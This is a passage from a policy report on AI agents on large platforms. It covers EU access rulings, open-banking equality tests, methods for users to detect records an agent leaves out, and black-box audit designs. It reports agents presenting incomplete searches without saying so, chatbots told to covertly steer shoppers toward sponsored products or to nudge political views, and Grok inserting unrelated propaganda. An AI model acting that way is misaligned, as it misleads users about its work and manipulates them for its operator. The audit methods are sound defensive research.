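ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, criticized the draft on economic grounds, arguing that it would discourage innovation and treat Google like a public utility. The argument is strongest against the duty to release every new function to rivals immediately, because Google would pay for the development and get no head start. By contrast, letting a rival's assistant use the home button is very unlikely to stop anyone from improving phones.

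### WhatsApp and the right to be reachable

The Commission has also acted on AI assistants in WhatsApp, but that case concerns whether people can reach a rival's assistant there at all. OpenAI, Perplexity and smaller companies such as Luzia used to offer assistants that people could message like any other business. They connected these assistants to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business API.

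On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced a policy banning general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's API, which left its own Meta AI as the only such assistant on WhatsApp. In March 2026 it readmitted the others for a fee. The European Commission announced on 9 June that Meta had five working days to restore the old terms, including free access (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). It had concluded that the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban.

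The Commission published the full decision on 20 October. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or for three years at most. It is an interim measure, so the Commission has found only that Meta appears "at first sight" to have broken the law.

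Meta said it would appeal. It complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a product that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint is partly reasonable, since OpenAI can afford to pay. But a company can also easily use a fee to restore a ban in practice, particularly when its own competing assistant pays nothing.

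The order gives users no right to data. A readmitted assistant receives the messages that people send to it, but it can't read their chats with friends or the records Meta holds about them. Users still need the GDPR or Article 6(9) of the DMA to get those. Article 6(7) does not apply to WhatsApp, which is neither an operating system nor a virtual assistant. The Commission relied instead on Article 102 of the EU treaty, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position.

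That article could reach platforms the DMA does not cover, but it is harder to use because the Commission must show that the company is dominant and that its conduct harms competition. The economic think tank Bruegel (2026) notes that such cases can take a decade to produce remedies, which is why interim orders matter. The Commission also stressed that Meta had built the API for outsiders and previously kept it open to them, so a platform that has never let agents in may have a better defence.

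### Social networks and the French opinion

Equal access for agents would not let someone leave a social network and keep in touch with the people on it, because that requires networks to exchange posts and messages with each other. Article 7 of the DMA already imposes such a duty on designated messaging services. The Commission had to consider extending it to social networks in its 2026 review, but left it unchanged. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in *European Commission Chooses to Keep EU Users Locked Up Behind Big Tech’s Gates* (Gullo, 2026) that connecting networks such as Facebook and TikTok could improve both privacy and flexibility. As the duty stands, a user can take ten years of posts to a new network, but a delegated agent has to go back to the old one and accept its terms to read friends' replies.

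France's competition authority, in its Opinion 26-A-05 of 17 July 2026 (summarised in Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*), also recommended fully enforcing existing rules before writing new ones. It asked enforcers to check whether people can in practice choose an agent other than the one built into a large company's products. It also urged companies to let outside agents work with their services and to let users change agents "without significant loss of information or functionality". The opinion is not binding, but the authority said it would keep monitoring the risks.

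The Autorité de la concurrence worries that companies with an operating system or messaging service can put their agents in front of far more people than a newcomer can. This advantage does not yet seem decisive. According to its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market in May 2026. Of the three, only Google has its own phone operating system, so newcomers have managed to grow as ordinary apps. But those apps mostly answered questions, and they may lose ground as people come to expect an assistant that can also operate their other apps.

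### How open banking measured equality

The EU has tried an equal-access rule before, in banking. Its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) required banks to let authorised companies read customers' payment accounts and start payments, with the customer's consent. Under technical rules that have applied since September 2019, a bank can either build a "dedicated interface" for these companies, usually an API, or let them use its ordinary online banking. If it builds a dedicated interface, the bank must ensure that it matches the availability and performance of its customer interface at all times and provides the same account information, apart from sensitive payment data.

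The European Banking Authority (EBA) set out in 2018 how banks should measure the availability and performance of their interfaces. For each day, a bank records how long each interface was working, its average response time in milliseconds, and the share of requests that failed because of an error by the bank. Downtime starts with the first of five consecutive requests that go unanswered for 30 seconds. The bank publishes the daily figures every quarter, next to those for its own website and app.

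Suppose a bank's app is down for 14 minutes one day and its dedicated interface for 72 (these figures are invented):

App: 1 − 14 ÷ 1,440 ≈ 99%

Dedicated interface: 1 − 72 ÷ 1,440 = 95%

Uptime of 95% might satisfy a contract, but it breaks the equality rule because the bank's own customers got 99%. If the bank's app had also been down for 72 minutes, the same poor service would have met the rule.

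The rules also require a fallback. If the dedicated interface fails, outside companies may identify themselves and use the customer interface until the bank repairs the dedicated one. A national authority can exempt a bank whose dedicated interface has passed testing, has been in wide use for three months and gets prompt repairs. The authority must withdraw the exemption if the interface falls short for more than two weeks in a row, and the bank then has two months to provide a fallback.

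An interface could be fast and reliable and still put customers off. In June 2020 the EBA explained that banks were creating unlawful obstacles if, for example, they made people type in their account number by hand or refused the fingerprint login that worked in their own app. The rules themselves also drove customers away by requiring them to prove their identity again every 90 days to keep an outside service connected, so the EU later extended the period to 180 days.

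The Commission's 2023 review found that banks' interfaces still varied in quality. The Commission proposed making dedicated interfaces compulsory for nearly all banks and listing forbidden obstacles. It also proposed dropping the permanent fallback, because maintaining two interfaces was expensive. That suggests the fallback was most useful as a threat while the new interfaces were still unreliable.

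Open banking also handled certification better than the Android decision does. National authorities, rather than banks, decide which companies may have access. A bank can block a company it suspects of fraud, but must report this to the authority immediately, and the authority can overrule the bank. Google's power to suspend agents would be much easier to accept on the same terms.

### A similar test for platform agents

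A test for platform agents could borrow most of the banking measures:

| What to compare | In open banking | For agents on a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Uptime of the dedicated interface and of online banking | Share of the day when each agent can use the platform |
| Speed | Average time to answer a request | Time the platform takes to answer each agent's calls |
| Errors | Share of requests that fail because of the bank | Share of tasks that fail because of the platform |
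| Data | The account information that customers can see | The records and fields that the platform agent can read |
| Friction | Obstacles that customers don't meet in the bank's own app | Extra logins, warnings and approvals for the outside agent |
| Changes | Three months' notice of changes to the interface | The date on which each agent gets a new function |

Errors are the hardest to measure, because an agent can fail at a task through its own fault. Suppose a regulator gives the platform's agent and an outside agent the same 200 tasks, such as finding an order and starting a return. The platform's agent completes 190 and the outside agent 150 (again, invented figures). The logs show that the platform refused a call or left out a field in 38 of the outside agent's 50 failures, but in only 4 of its own agent's 10. The failure rates for which the platform is responsible are:

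Outside agent: 38 ÷ 200 = 19%

Platform agent: 4 ÷ 200 = 2%

Only 12 of the outside agent's 50 failures are its maker's responsibility. Without logs for both agents, the platform could blame all 50 on the competitor's model.

Google's rivals will see less of this evidence than they would have under the April draft, which required Google to prepare public versions of all its progress reports. According to Wolters Kluwer, the final decision requires public versions automatically only for the final report on each feature, and for the others if the Commission asks. The final text also broadens several requirements from providing an API to providing an ability, so the Commission will more often have to test what an agent can do. Quarterly figures like those of the banks would let competitors spot a problem and complain, with little work for the regulator.

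The fallback used in banking is harder to apply here because banks always have a website for their customers, while a platform that answers only through its own agent may have no page for rival agents to use. The rule would have to name another route, such as an API or a data export, and require the platform to keep it working.

Even a perfect score would show only that the platform's agent and an outside agent get the same treatment. If both can reach only the same 81 of a user's 40,000 records, they have equal access, but the user can't tell from either agent's answers that the other 39,919 are missing.

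## Testing whether an agent leaves out your records

An agent's answer often doesn't show that records are missing. A user can look for gaps by comparing the answer with records they know exist, such as orders they have receipts for. If the agent returns 150 of 200 known orders, it may well have left out about a quarter of the others too. The test takes a spreadsheet and a few evenings. How reliable the result is depends mostly on where the known records came from.

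### How often AI models miss items

An early test, *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), gave 14 language models two versions of a poem, a number sequence or a set of code changes. The second version lacked about a tenth of the lines, and the models had to list the missing ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest F1 score, 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6%. F1 combines *recall*, the share of the missing lines that a model lists, with *precision*, the share of the lines it lists that are actually missing. Three of the models also tried to spot added lines, and each scored at least 86%. Fu and colleagues suspect that missing lines are harder to detect because the models' attention mechanism, which links each part of a text to other relevant parts, has nothing to link to in a gap.

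Newer models have replaced all of those, but finding everything in a large collection is still hard. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested three agents on collections of up to 290,956 documents, asking for every document that met a condition, such as every contract clause of a certain type. Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.9% of the right documents on average, GPT-6-Astra 69.6% and GPT-6.1-Sol 62.8%. Between 35% and 40% of what they returned was wrong.

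The models could identify the relevant documents when they read them. All three had F1 scores of about 93% or 94% when sorting 100 documents, half of them relevant. In the large collections, however, the two OpenAI models didn't read most of the text, but wrote keyword rules and ran them over the files. In one run, 98.9% of the documents never appeared in the model's input. These two models' recall fell from at least 80% on a tenth of each collection to about 50% on the full collection. Opus 5.5 mostly divided the documents among dozens of sub-agents, and its recall barely fell, but it cost far more.

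In 184 of 200 runs, the OpenAI agents also didn't mention in their final message that the search was incomplete. Opus 5.5 mentioned it in 72 of 100 runs. A user therefore can't assume that an answer is complete just because it has no warning.

These percentages do not predict how well a platform's agent will perform. Most of the tasks required judgement, such as spotting a claim that contradicts its source, whereas a database query can return every order from May. But *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) points out that many of the tools agents use return only the first page or a capped result, without indicating what they left out. A better model would not fix this, because it would never receive that information.

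*Copilot Retrieval of Emails*, a user's post on Microsoft's forum, describes what may be a similar problem. Microsoft's Copilot reported 525 emails on a subject, listed five as a "sample", and added only five to ten more when the user asked for the rest. Repeated attempts sometimes returned the same emails and sometimes different ones. This is one person's report, but anyone can check for the same behaviour in their own account.

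### The test, step by step

Suppose the user of the shopping platform with 12,000 records wants to test how its agent handles orders, searches and messages to customer service.

1. Make a reference list of records that certainly exist, with the category, date and any reference number of each.
2. Ask the agent for one category and one period at a time, for example "List every order I placed in 2024, with the order number, date and price." If the list seems to stop early, ask for the rest.
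3. Save each answer with the exact question and the time.
4. Ask the same questions in four more new conversations, preferably on different days. Turn off the agent's memory if possible, so that it can't reuse an earlier answer.
5. Match the answers to the reference list in a spreadsheet.
6. Label each known record as correct, returned with an error, covered only by a summary such as "several kitchen items", or missing.

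The user has placed 340 orders since 2018. Asking about each year from 2018 to 2026 takes nine questions, or 45 if the user repeats them in five conversations, and the other categories need their own questions. This is tedious, so a user with less patience could test only the category they care about most.

### Where the known records come from

A data export is usually the longest list available, but it may have gaps too. The most thorough check is by Karnam, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer*. In late 2024 they ran automated accounts that watched short videos on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, recorded what each account did, and then requested its data. TikTok's export listed every video, and YouTube's listed 99.5%. Instagram's matched the recordings for the home feed but left out videos watched in the separate Reels feed, although it listed the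 accounts' likes there.

Some entries disappeared between exports. One later YouTube export lacked 12% of the entries in an earlier one. Most of these were advertisements, and the others were videos that YouTube no longer carried. Instagram dropped 6% of an account's likes between two exports a week apart. Karnam and colleagues used only one automated account per platform for these comparisons, so the percentages may not apply to other people. They also collected exports from real users. Some TikTok users received about 180 days of viewing history and others about 455.

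Smaller studies have found both complete and incomplete exports. For *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), three researchers recorded their screens while watching TikTok for about ten minutes, and their exports contained every video they had watched. In *Exploring the relationship between YouTube video characteristics and a viewer’s mental health*, the viewing histories of 8 of 45 participants did not download completely, for technical reasons the researchers could not identify. During the research for *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, Facebook changed the structure of its export, and the researchers' software could no longer read an unknown number of the files.

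An export is good evidence that the records in it exist, but it doesn't show that no others do. It helps to combine two exports downloaded at least a week apart, then add records from outside the platform. For a shop, these could be confirmation emails, card statements and browser history.

The user can also create records for the test, for example by saving twenty unusual products to a wish list or searching for "left-handed tin opener". The user then knows which records the agent should find without relying on the platform's export. But the agent may not be able to find the new records for a few days, and they don't show how it treats older data, such as records from 2019.

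### Wording the questions and matching the answers

Asking about short periods is worth the extra questions. In the *MExAS* tests, all three agents found nearly everything in the two smallest collections, which were roughly small enough to fit within a model's input.

Telling the agent how many records to expect may lead it to add false ones, so it is better to leave the number out. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked eight open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) to extract items such as requests from emails. When the instructions set a minimum above the true number of items, the share of lists that were too long rose from 34.5% to 55.4%. Most of the extra entries were real text of the wrong kind, such as an email's sign-off, so they were hard to spot. Telling the models that fewer items were fine removed the effect on average, but they then missed more true items.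 Commercial models may behave differently, but leaving out the number has no downside.

Asking an agent whether it has left anything out is also a poor test. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed facts from notes of medical consultations and had models score each damaged note against the intact one. Across eight ways of asking, the models scored the damaged note lower only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%. For notes with added or altered facts, the figure was 79% to 94%. Results improved when a model first listed the facts from the consultation and then checked each one, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the intact ones.

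After the agent has listed the user's records, the user should ask about each missing one individually, as in "Did I order a kettle on 4 May 2024?" Because the question supplies the details, a model that tends to agree may say yes without finding the record. The user can check for this by also asking about invented orders. If the agent confirms 4 of 20 invented orders, its other confirmations are weak evidence that it found the real ones.

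If the agent can run a database search and return the results as a file, the user should ask for that as well. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models short lists of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". Models from one family judged single words with F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.77, depending on their size, but scored 0.26 to 0.48 when they wrote out all the words that fitted. When they wrote the rule as a small program instead, the score was about 0.99. These models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning almost closed the gap for GPT-5.1, so a current agent may do much better at writing lists, though a program is still easier to check.

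Chen and colleagues also planted errors in lists and asked models to review them. The models caught additions six to seven times as often as omissions. That is a good reason to compare the agent's answers with the reference list in a spreadsheet instead of asking a model to do it.

Matching records by reference number is the most reliable method. Without reference numbers, the user can match on date, price and product, allowing for small differences in time. Karnam and colleagues found that Instagram's timestamps differed from their own by up to a minute, and that changed usernames broke some matches. If the agent returns a record that is not on the reference list, either the list is incomplete or the model made the record up, and the user should check the platform's pages to find out which.

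### How many known records are enough

Suppose the agent leaves out a share *p* of all records at random. The chance that it returns any one known record is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it returns all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one gap is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of records are missing, 59 known records are enough for a 95% chance of noticing:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

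| Share missing | Known records needed for a 95% chance of at least one gap |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

By the same formula, if all *n* known records come back, the user can be 95% confident that the missing share is below the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small shares, this limit is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. With 300 records, it is about 1%, so as many as 120 of the platform's 12,000 records could still be missing.

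These figures can be badly wrong if the agent leaves out a particular kind of record. Suppose it omits 600 of the 12,000 records (5%), and all 600 are complaints the user sent. If the user's 59 known records are all orders, the chance of finding a gap is zero, not 95%. A random sample of all 12,000 records would still work, because it would probably include a complaint. But the user doesn't have all 12,000 to draw from, and tends to have receipts for orders and little evidence of anything else.

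Sampling by category reduces this problem. If the user checks 59 known records in each of six categories, 354 in total, they have a 95% chance of noticing if any particular category is missing 5% of its records. The records in each category should be chosen at random from the whole period, because an agent may lose an entire month at once, in which case 59 orders from one December would reveal little more than a single order.

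Results for small categories remain uncertain. If the user knows of only 12 complaints and the agent returns all of them, up to about 22% of the complaints could still be missing. Some categories can't be sampled at all. For example, the label "likely to return goods" won't be on a reference list unless the platform has already disclosed it.

### Estimating how many records exist

Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of the total. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Here the user's log is the first catch and the agent's answer is the second. Suppose the log has 200 records, the agent returns 180, and 150 are on both lists:

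Estimated total: 200 × 180 ÷ 150 = 240

Estimated completeness: 180 ÷ 240 = 75%

The two lists contain 230 different records, so the estimate implies that another 10 exist that neither the user nor the agent found. The 75% completeness figure is more reliable than the estimated total because it is just the share of logged records that the agent returned (150 ÷ 200). If 18 of the agent's 180 records are invented, the estimated total falls to 216 (200 × 162 ÷ 150), but completeness stays at 75%.

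*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010*, which combined two registers in this way, lists the method's conditions. The matching must be accurate. If the user misses 15 of the 150 matches because the dates look different, the estimated total rises to 267 and completeness falls to 67.5%. The set of records must not change between the two lists, so the user should test a period that has already ended. Every record must have the same chance of being on a list, and being on one list must not affect its chance of being on the other.

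The last two conditions rarely hold for personal data. People remember and log their orders better than their searches, and an agent may find orders more easily too. The same 200, 180 and 150 records could break down like this:

| | Logged | Returned | On both lists | Estimated total | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 160 | 153 | 144 | 170 | 90% |
| Searches | 40 | 27 | 6 | 180 | 15% |
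| Sum of the two categories | 200 | 180 | 150 | 350 | 51% |

Estimating each category separately raises the estimated total from 240 to 350 and lowers the share of records the agent returns from three quarters to about half. The figure for searches is rough because it depends on only six matches. The agent could be returning anywhere from about 6% to 30% of searches, but even 30% is far below the figure for orders.

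Using the platform's own export as the log can cause the same error. If the engineers never connected the returns database to the export or the agent, its records are missing from both, and the agent looks more complete than it is. Public health researchers have met this problem with disease registers. In the Belgian study *Legionnaires’ disease*, one of the two lists came from microbiologists who were also legally required to report cases to the other. According to the study, this could make the number of cases look too low and the reporting look more complete than it was.

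The formula can also overestimate the total. If the user logs only purchases made in the phone app while the agent mostly finds those made on the website, the lists might share just 60 records. The formula would then give a total of 600, which is probably far too high.

With only two lists, the user can't test whether they are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of such studies, recommends at least three sources. For the shopper, card statements could be the third. If the agent returns 90% of the card purchases that the user logged but only 50% of those the user didn't log, the log and the agent's list tend to include the same purchases, and the estimated total is too low.

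### Random error, a search limit or a deliberate rule

Repeating the test helps to separate chance from fixed causes. If the agent missed each record with a 25% chance every time, independently of the other sessions, the chance of missing the same record in all five conversations would be:

0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001

By chance alone, an average of about 0.2 of 200 known records would never appear, so usually none. If 30 of the 200 never appear, something other than chance is almost certainly keeping them out. The user can then look at what those 30 have in common.

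| What the user sees | Likely cause | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Different records are missing each time | Variation in how the model searches or writes | Shorter periods, or a file instead of a written list |
| Lists stop at the same number, such as 25 | A limit on search results | Ask for the rest, or halve the period |
| The agent finds a record when asked about it but never lists it | The search ranks the record too low, or an instruction keeps lists short | Ask for that category alone |
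| A whole category or period is always missing | A permission, a filter, an instruction or an unconnected database | Read the help pages, then make a formal request |

Some search limits are public. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Additional meeting results in Copilot responses* (2026) gave Copilot's limit as 25 meetings and announced plans to raise it. A user who gets exactly 25 meetings in a busy month has probably hit the limit. Microsoft's *Show more results in Copilot Chat* (2025) describes a feature that lets users type "show me more" to continue where the last list ended.

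Some deliberate rules are public too. According to Microsoft's *Why am I seeing limited results?*, an organisation's administrator can restrict which of its content appears in Copilot. Employees then see only content from a chosen list of sites and from sites they visit often, plus files they own, have used or have received directly. Anyone testing Copilot under this rule would find that certain documents never appeared, whatever they asked, and could learn why from the help page but not from the test alone.

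A user can narrow down why an agent left out a record by asking about that record specifically. *MemAudit* (2026), which tested the memory systems of AI agents, found that information was often stored but the normal search couldn't reach it. The researchers could check this by having the system output everything in its store, which a user can't do. But if the agent produces the correct price and date of a missing order when given only its number, the platform holds the order and the agent has permission to read it. The cause is then the search, the model or the operator's instructions.

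If the agent never finds the record, the user can't do much from outside to learn why. For example, the agent might never mention the user's complaints because the platform told it not to, an engineer forgot to connect the complaints database, or a filter wrongly classified the messages as someone else's data. The answers would look the same in each case. The agent's explanation doesn't settle which one it is, because it may be a guess.

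A deliberate rule can also produce omissions that look random. An instruction to keep answers short, for example, might make the agent drop different records each time. The line between a limit and a rule isn't always clear either, since someone at the company chose the limit of 25, perhaps to save money or because longer lists are hard to read. Finding out why the agent left out a record requires the platform's instructions and logs, or at least tests on many accounts that differ in only one respect.

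A user's right to a copy of their records does not depend on why the agent left them out. The user can attach the list of missing records to an access request and ask for each one by its date and reference number.

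## Independent audits of withholding and distortion

A user's list of missing records shows how the agent treated one person, but not whether it gives fuller answers to paying subscribers, favours the platform's own products or hides the same topic from everyone. Researchers, journalists, consumer groups and regulators can investigate these patterns by comparing answers across many accounts. Most of them can't see a platform's code or internal data, so they run a *black-box audit*, which uses only a system's inputs and outputs.

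An agent may omit a user's complaints because it isn't connected to the complaints database. To test this, an auditor can set up some accounts that complain about the platform's delivery service and others that complain about an outside seller. If the agent reports only the complaints about sellers, a missing connection becomes a less likely explanation, though the platform may store the two kinds of complaint separately.

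### Four ways to run an audit

| Design | What the auditor does | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Creates accounts that differ in one respect and asks them all the same questions | Whether that difference changes the answers | The accounts have short, artificial histories |
| Donated data | Collects answers and exports from volunteers | What real users receive | Volunteers are not typical and differ in many ways at once |
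| Paired questions | Asks one account two questions that differ in one detail | Whether the agent treats two topics differently | A change of wording can alter an answer for innocent reasons |
| Inside access | Reads the agent's instructions, filters and logs | Why the agent left something out | It needs the platform's cooperation or a legal power |

An auditor who creates test accounts knows what data the platform should hold about them, apart from its inferences. But platforms usually forbid fake accounts. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a US federal court held that researchers who wanted to test job sites for discrimination would not commit a crime under the CFAA merely by breaking the sites' terms. Platforms can still close such accounts.

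The right of access lets volunteers request their data and donate them to auditors. Donated data come from accounts with years of history, which a test account can't imitate. But if the agent omits 12% of the women's orders and 8% of the men's, the gap may exist because the women who volunteered have older accounts. An auditor who didn't record the accounts' ages can't rule out that explanation.

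Auditors with access to a platform's internal systems can tell whether its agent withheld or distorted information because of an instruction or an engineering mistake, if the logs record what the agent retrieved and dropped. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year and give the auditors the data they need. But the platform chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

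The designs work well in sequence. Auditors may find a suspicious pattern in donated data. They can then use test accounts to isolate its cause and the logs to explain it.

Auditors also have to test the version that people use. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, three times each. A fraction of a second after each answer, they sent the same question to the company's API. They measured overlap as the number of sites cited in both answers divided by the number cited in either. If each answer cites five sites and they share one, the overlap is 1 ÷ 9, or 11%. The average overlap was 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini.

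Part of the gap may come from a difference in models, since ChatGPT's website didn't tell logged-out visitors which model they were using. An auditor who uses the API because it is easier to automate could draw conclusions about answers that no customer sees.

### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose an auditor plants a complaint in every test account and asks the agent to list all complaints. The agent omits the planted complaint from 10% of answers to subscribers and 15% of answers to everyone else. In a small sample, that gap could easily be due to chance.

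Auditors commonly accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). If the two omission rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their average is *p̄*, the number of answers needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)))² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. With rates of 10% and 15%:

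*n* = (0.917 + 0.393)² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 686

The audit therefore needs 1,372 answers in total. Larger gaps need far fewer answers to detect. Distinguishing 10% from 20% takes 199 answers per group, while distinguishing 10% from 11% takes almost 15,000.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, which they aren't if the auditor asks each account ten times. If answers from the same account have a correlation of 0.1, ten of them are worth only about five independent ones:

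10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 5.3

The auditor would then need about 1,300 answers per group, from 130 accounts. Testing many topics also raises the risk of false alarms. At the 5% level, an auditor who compares 20 topics should expect one false alarm on average, even if the agent treats all the topics alike. The usual remedy is to name the main comparison in advance or to require stronger evidence for each comparison.

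### What audits of news answers found

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to run one of the largest audits of AI assistants. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. In June and July 2025, journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers to news questions.

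The EBU-BBC report found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI-generated answers. Sourcing problems were the most common of these, affecting 31% of answers, and included crediting a broadcaster with a false claim it never made. Major accuracy errors affected 20%, according to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. The security association ASIS notes that 81% of answers had a problem when minor ones are included.

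The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers and in under 25% of each rival's. The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because assistants compete with them for readers and use their work, and newer products have since replaced the ones they tested, but the gap is still hard to dismiss. Most of Gemini's sourcing errors were therefore probably avoidable with the technology of the time. The study doesn't show that any company wanted its assistant to mislead people.

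The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

A more recent, narrower test had better results. NPR, the American public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but that AI summaries above search results did worse.

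Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement. A shopping agent could fail in the same way by listing every order accurately but summarising twelve angry complaints as "occasional feedback". A test that only counts records would miss this, so an audit of distortion needs people to compare the summary with the original records.

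Those people also need to see several wordings of each question. The toolkit that the EBU and BBC published with their study lists excessive sensitivity to wording and refusing legitimate questions among the ways assistants fail. If a paired test uses only one wording per topic, they could mistake either fault for a hidden rule.

### Agents that promote sponsors

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on commercial steering. In the experiment, 2,012 regular ebook readers chose a Kindle title using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. A randomly selected fifth of the books counted as sponsored. If promotion had no effect, about 20% of people would choose a sponsored book.

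| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

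The detection score measures what share of the books a person identified as promoted were actually sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero. Labels improved detection but didn't significantly reduce the number of people who chose a sponsored book. The chatbot had somewhat less influence when it hid the promotion, but people still chose sponsored books much more often than they did with neutral descriptions.

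Participants did not seem to feel cheated. They were about equally likely to keep their book rather than take a dollar, whichever system they had used. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping them fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. The researchers wrote the instructions themselves and no shop took part, so the experiment shows how well a shop could steer its customers, not whether any shop does. Regulators can't rely on complaints to find steering, because only 14.6% of the people who faced hidden persuasion reported any bias.

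An outside auditor would have a harder job than Salvi and colleagues, who knew which books were sponsored and had made sure those books were no better than the rest on average. A real shop's sponsored products may sell well because they are good. The auditor would need to compare the agent's choices with an independent ranking, or find products whose sponsorship began or ended on a known date.

An agent can steer a shopper through the questions it asks, even when the final recommendation is honest. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a test with simulated shoppers in which only the agent's questions depended on sponsorship. If a sponsored laptop had a long battery life but a heavy case, for example, the agent could ask how many hours the shopper works away from a socket, but never whether they will carry the laptop every day. The system that makes the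 final recommendation has no information about the sponsor and picks the best match for the answers it receives. An auditor who saved only the recommendation would find nothing wrong with it, so the audit has to record the questions as well.

Users may have a simple defence against the cruder kind of steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on twelve models and found that a short instruction from the user removed the preference for sponsored products on all of them, except when the sponsored products were harmful, where comparison shopping does not help. An auditor could use the same instruction in a paired test, and examine the agent's ordinary advice more closely if its first choice regularly changes when the shopper asks for a neutral table.

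Assistants from different companies also differ in how confidently they recommend products. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT expressed a preference in the first person ("my pick") in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. This doesn't show that ChatGPT favoured advertisers. The answers were also unstable. Each assistant called a product "best" on one attempt but not on another for between 27% and 40% of the questions, so an auditor who asks each question only once may mistake chance for bias.

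### How much hidden slant changes opinions

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The behaviour was too crude to miss. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a subtler chatbot could change people's minds.

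The researchers built their own assistant and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 participants to one of three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the case.

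The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. These shifts are equivalent to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a monthly payment of $1,500. The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. Weekly surveys gave no sign that the effect was growing.

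The chatbot mostly lacked opportunities. Participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, but basic income came up in only two or three over the whole period. After five weeks, two thirds of the group had not encountered it at all, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the site. Even then, 40% never did. If the campaign affected only the people who saw it, its average effect on them was still small:

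0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

This is fairly reassuring about political topics that people seldom discuss with a chatbot, but less so about an agent that speaks for its operator, because a user who asks a platform's agent what the platform knows about them, or whether its fees are fair, has already raised the sensitive topic.

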